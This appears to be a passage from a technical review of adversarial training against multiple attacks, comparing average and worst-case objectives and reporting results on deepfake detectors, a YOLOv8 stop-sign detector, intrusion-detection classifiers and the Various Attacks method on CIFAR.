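$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

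The worst-case rule lowers only the highest of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Suppose one network has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 under two attacks, while another has a loss of 0.7 under both. The first network is better under the average rule because its mean loss is 0.6 rather than 0.7, but the second is better under the worst-case rule because its highest loss is 0.7 rather than 1.0. The worst-case rule is appropriate when an adversary can try every attack and use whichever works.

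Training on combined attacks under either rule may leave a classifier less robust to one attack than training on that attack alone. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 gives losses of about 0.69 for classifier a and 0.60 for classifier b, so training on that attack alone selects b. Changing one feature by up to 0.5 gives losses of about 0.64 for a and 0.91 for b. When the defender combines the two attacks, both rules select a, which is more vulnerable to the L-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar effect in real networks. Those trained on combined attacks were less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

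Both rules also multiply the computation, since three ten-step attacks need 30 gradients per image. Maini, Wong and Kolter reduced the computation by combining the norms in a single attack. At each step, their method computes one gradient, tries the best step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Comparing these steps takes an extra forward pass for each norm.

The deepfake study simply divided its adversarial examples equally between the attacks. Training on all three brought their average success rate down to 1.1%, but these were the same attacks and the same types of detector as in training. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out, it succeeded about 30% to 36% of the time:

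| Training | Attack left out | Success rate of that attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and FPBA | PGD | 29.7% |
| PGD and FPBA | FGSM | 29.7% |
| PGD and FGSM | FPBA | 35.7% |

PGD still succeeded about half the time after training on FGSM or FPBA alone, but much less often after training on both. However, adding FGSM to PGD training raised FPBA's success rate from 29.5% to 35.7%. Adding a second attack to training therefore doesn't always help against a third, perhaps because it leaves fewer examples of the first.

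Training on the mixture of attacks barely lowered the detectors' AUC on unaltered images from the same dataset, from 95.4% to 95.1%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. But on Celeb-DF-V2, a different set of deepfakes, the attacks' average success rate rose from 53.0% to 59.1% when the attacker used the same type of detector.

Chen and colleagues retrained the stop-sign detector YOLOv8 on 416 altered images from one attack at a time, or on a mixture of 104 images from each of four attacks. The table gives detection accuracy (mAP50) on altered test images.

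| Training | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.49% | 72.65% | 95.09% | 88.97% |
| Random noise | – | 89.27% | 95.62% | 83.98% |
| FGSM | 94.46% | – | 95.13% | 87.83% |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85% | 85.60% | – | 85.61% |
| RP2 | 55.13% | 40.78% | 88.13% | – |
| Mixture | 90.57% | 88.63% | 87.90% | 81.95% |

Training on RP2, the attack on the sign's surface, transferred worst and made the detector far more vulnerable to FGSM, much as elastic training did on ImageNet. Training on the mixture avoided this and helped considerably against noise and FGSM. On Auto-PGD and RP2 images, it lowered mAP50 by about seven points, although the detector found more of the signs. Training on noise alone worked slightly better than the mixture against FGSM, Auto-PGD and RP2, so the extra attacks brought no clear advantage for this task.

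The mixture worked better for estimating distance. For cars within 20 metres, it reduced the average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres, which was lower than the error after training on any single attack other than Auto-PGD. However, on noisy images of cars 60 to 80 metres away, the retrained model underestimated the distance by an average of 43 metres, while the original model's average error was 0.14 metres. A driver-assistance system with that error could brake for a car that was still far away.

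DUMBer also found that training on a mix of FGSM and PGD examples lowered its networks' average F1 score on unaltered images by 4.26%. The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms in one measure. The other strategies changed it by less than 0.2%. Training on FGSM or PGD separately caused no such loss, so the loss seems to come from combining them.

### Mixtures that include JSMA

Most training mixtures that include JSMA come from intrusion detection, where inputs have few features. *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Haroon and Ali, 2023) trained classifiers on examples from JSMA, PGD and BIM with momentum, then tested them on FGSM. The final system combined decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and logistic regression.

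| Dataset | Unaltered records, before and after | FGSM records, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80.0% → 93.0% | 65.0% → 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73.0% → 85.0% | 52.0% → 78.0% |
| CICIDS17 | 99.8% → 99.8% | 82.7% → 99.9% |

Such large gains on unaltered records are unusual for adversarial training. Haroon and Ali say they made the adversarial examples from the test set. If the adversarial examples used in training came from the same records, the classifiers had already seen slightly altered versions of the test data. The attacks also ran on a separate neural network, and there was no version of the mixture without JSMA, so the experiment can't show what JSMA contributed.

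Haroon and Ali summarise an earlier study that trained intrusion detectors on three of four attacks (FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and tested them on the fourth. Before adversarial training, the attacks lowered AUC by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS17. Afterwards, the held-out attack lowered it by 4% and 18%. This is better evidence that training on a mixture of attacks can protect against a new one, though a deep image classifier may behave quite differently from these detectors.

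### Giving each class its own attack

Khamaiseh and colleagues use several attacks without running all of them on every image. Their method, Various Attacks (VA), assigns one attack to each class of images at a time. It divides training into phases with increasingly strong attacks, and within each phase every class meets every attack. The last assignment in a phase aims the strongest attacks at the most vulnerable classes, as follows:

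1. Calculate the average loss that each attack causes on each class.
2. Take the class with the highest average loss over all the attacks.
3. Give it the attack that causes the highest loss on that class.
4. Remove that attack from the list and continue with the next most vulnerable class.

This greedy procedure doesn't always find the highest total loss. Suppose two attacks cause losses of 3.0 and 2.8 on cats, and 2.0 and 1.0 on trucks. Cats are more vulnerable, so they get the first attack, and trucks get the second. The total loss is 4.0, but swapping the attacks would give 4.8.

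The table compares VA with other methods on CIFAR-10. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and "CW" is the Carlini-Wagner attack run for 20 steps.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | CW | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.89% | 57.78% | 49.90% | 51.68% | 48.32% |
| TRADES | 84.58% | 60.18% | 52.95% | 55.53% | 52.02% |
| VA | 91.15% | 64.98% | 56.52% | 68.71% | 55.74% |

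VA did better than PGD training and TRADES on every measure, including accuracy on unaltered images. But it was less accurate against FGSM than against 20-step PGD, a warning sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy was also 13 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD, compared with a drop of about three points for PGD training. An attack designed for VA might therefore reduce its robust accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, VA beat PGD training by only about one point, both under AutoAttack (25.93% vs. 24.90%) and on unaltered images (61.90% vs. 60.73%).

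The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. In separate tests on CIFAR-100, adding Carlini-Wagner or BIM with momentum to the mixture raised accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, while adding FGSM lowered both considerably. Khamaiseh and colleagues therefore judged FGSM unsuitable for the mixture, even though it takes the least computation.
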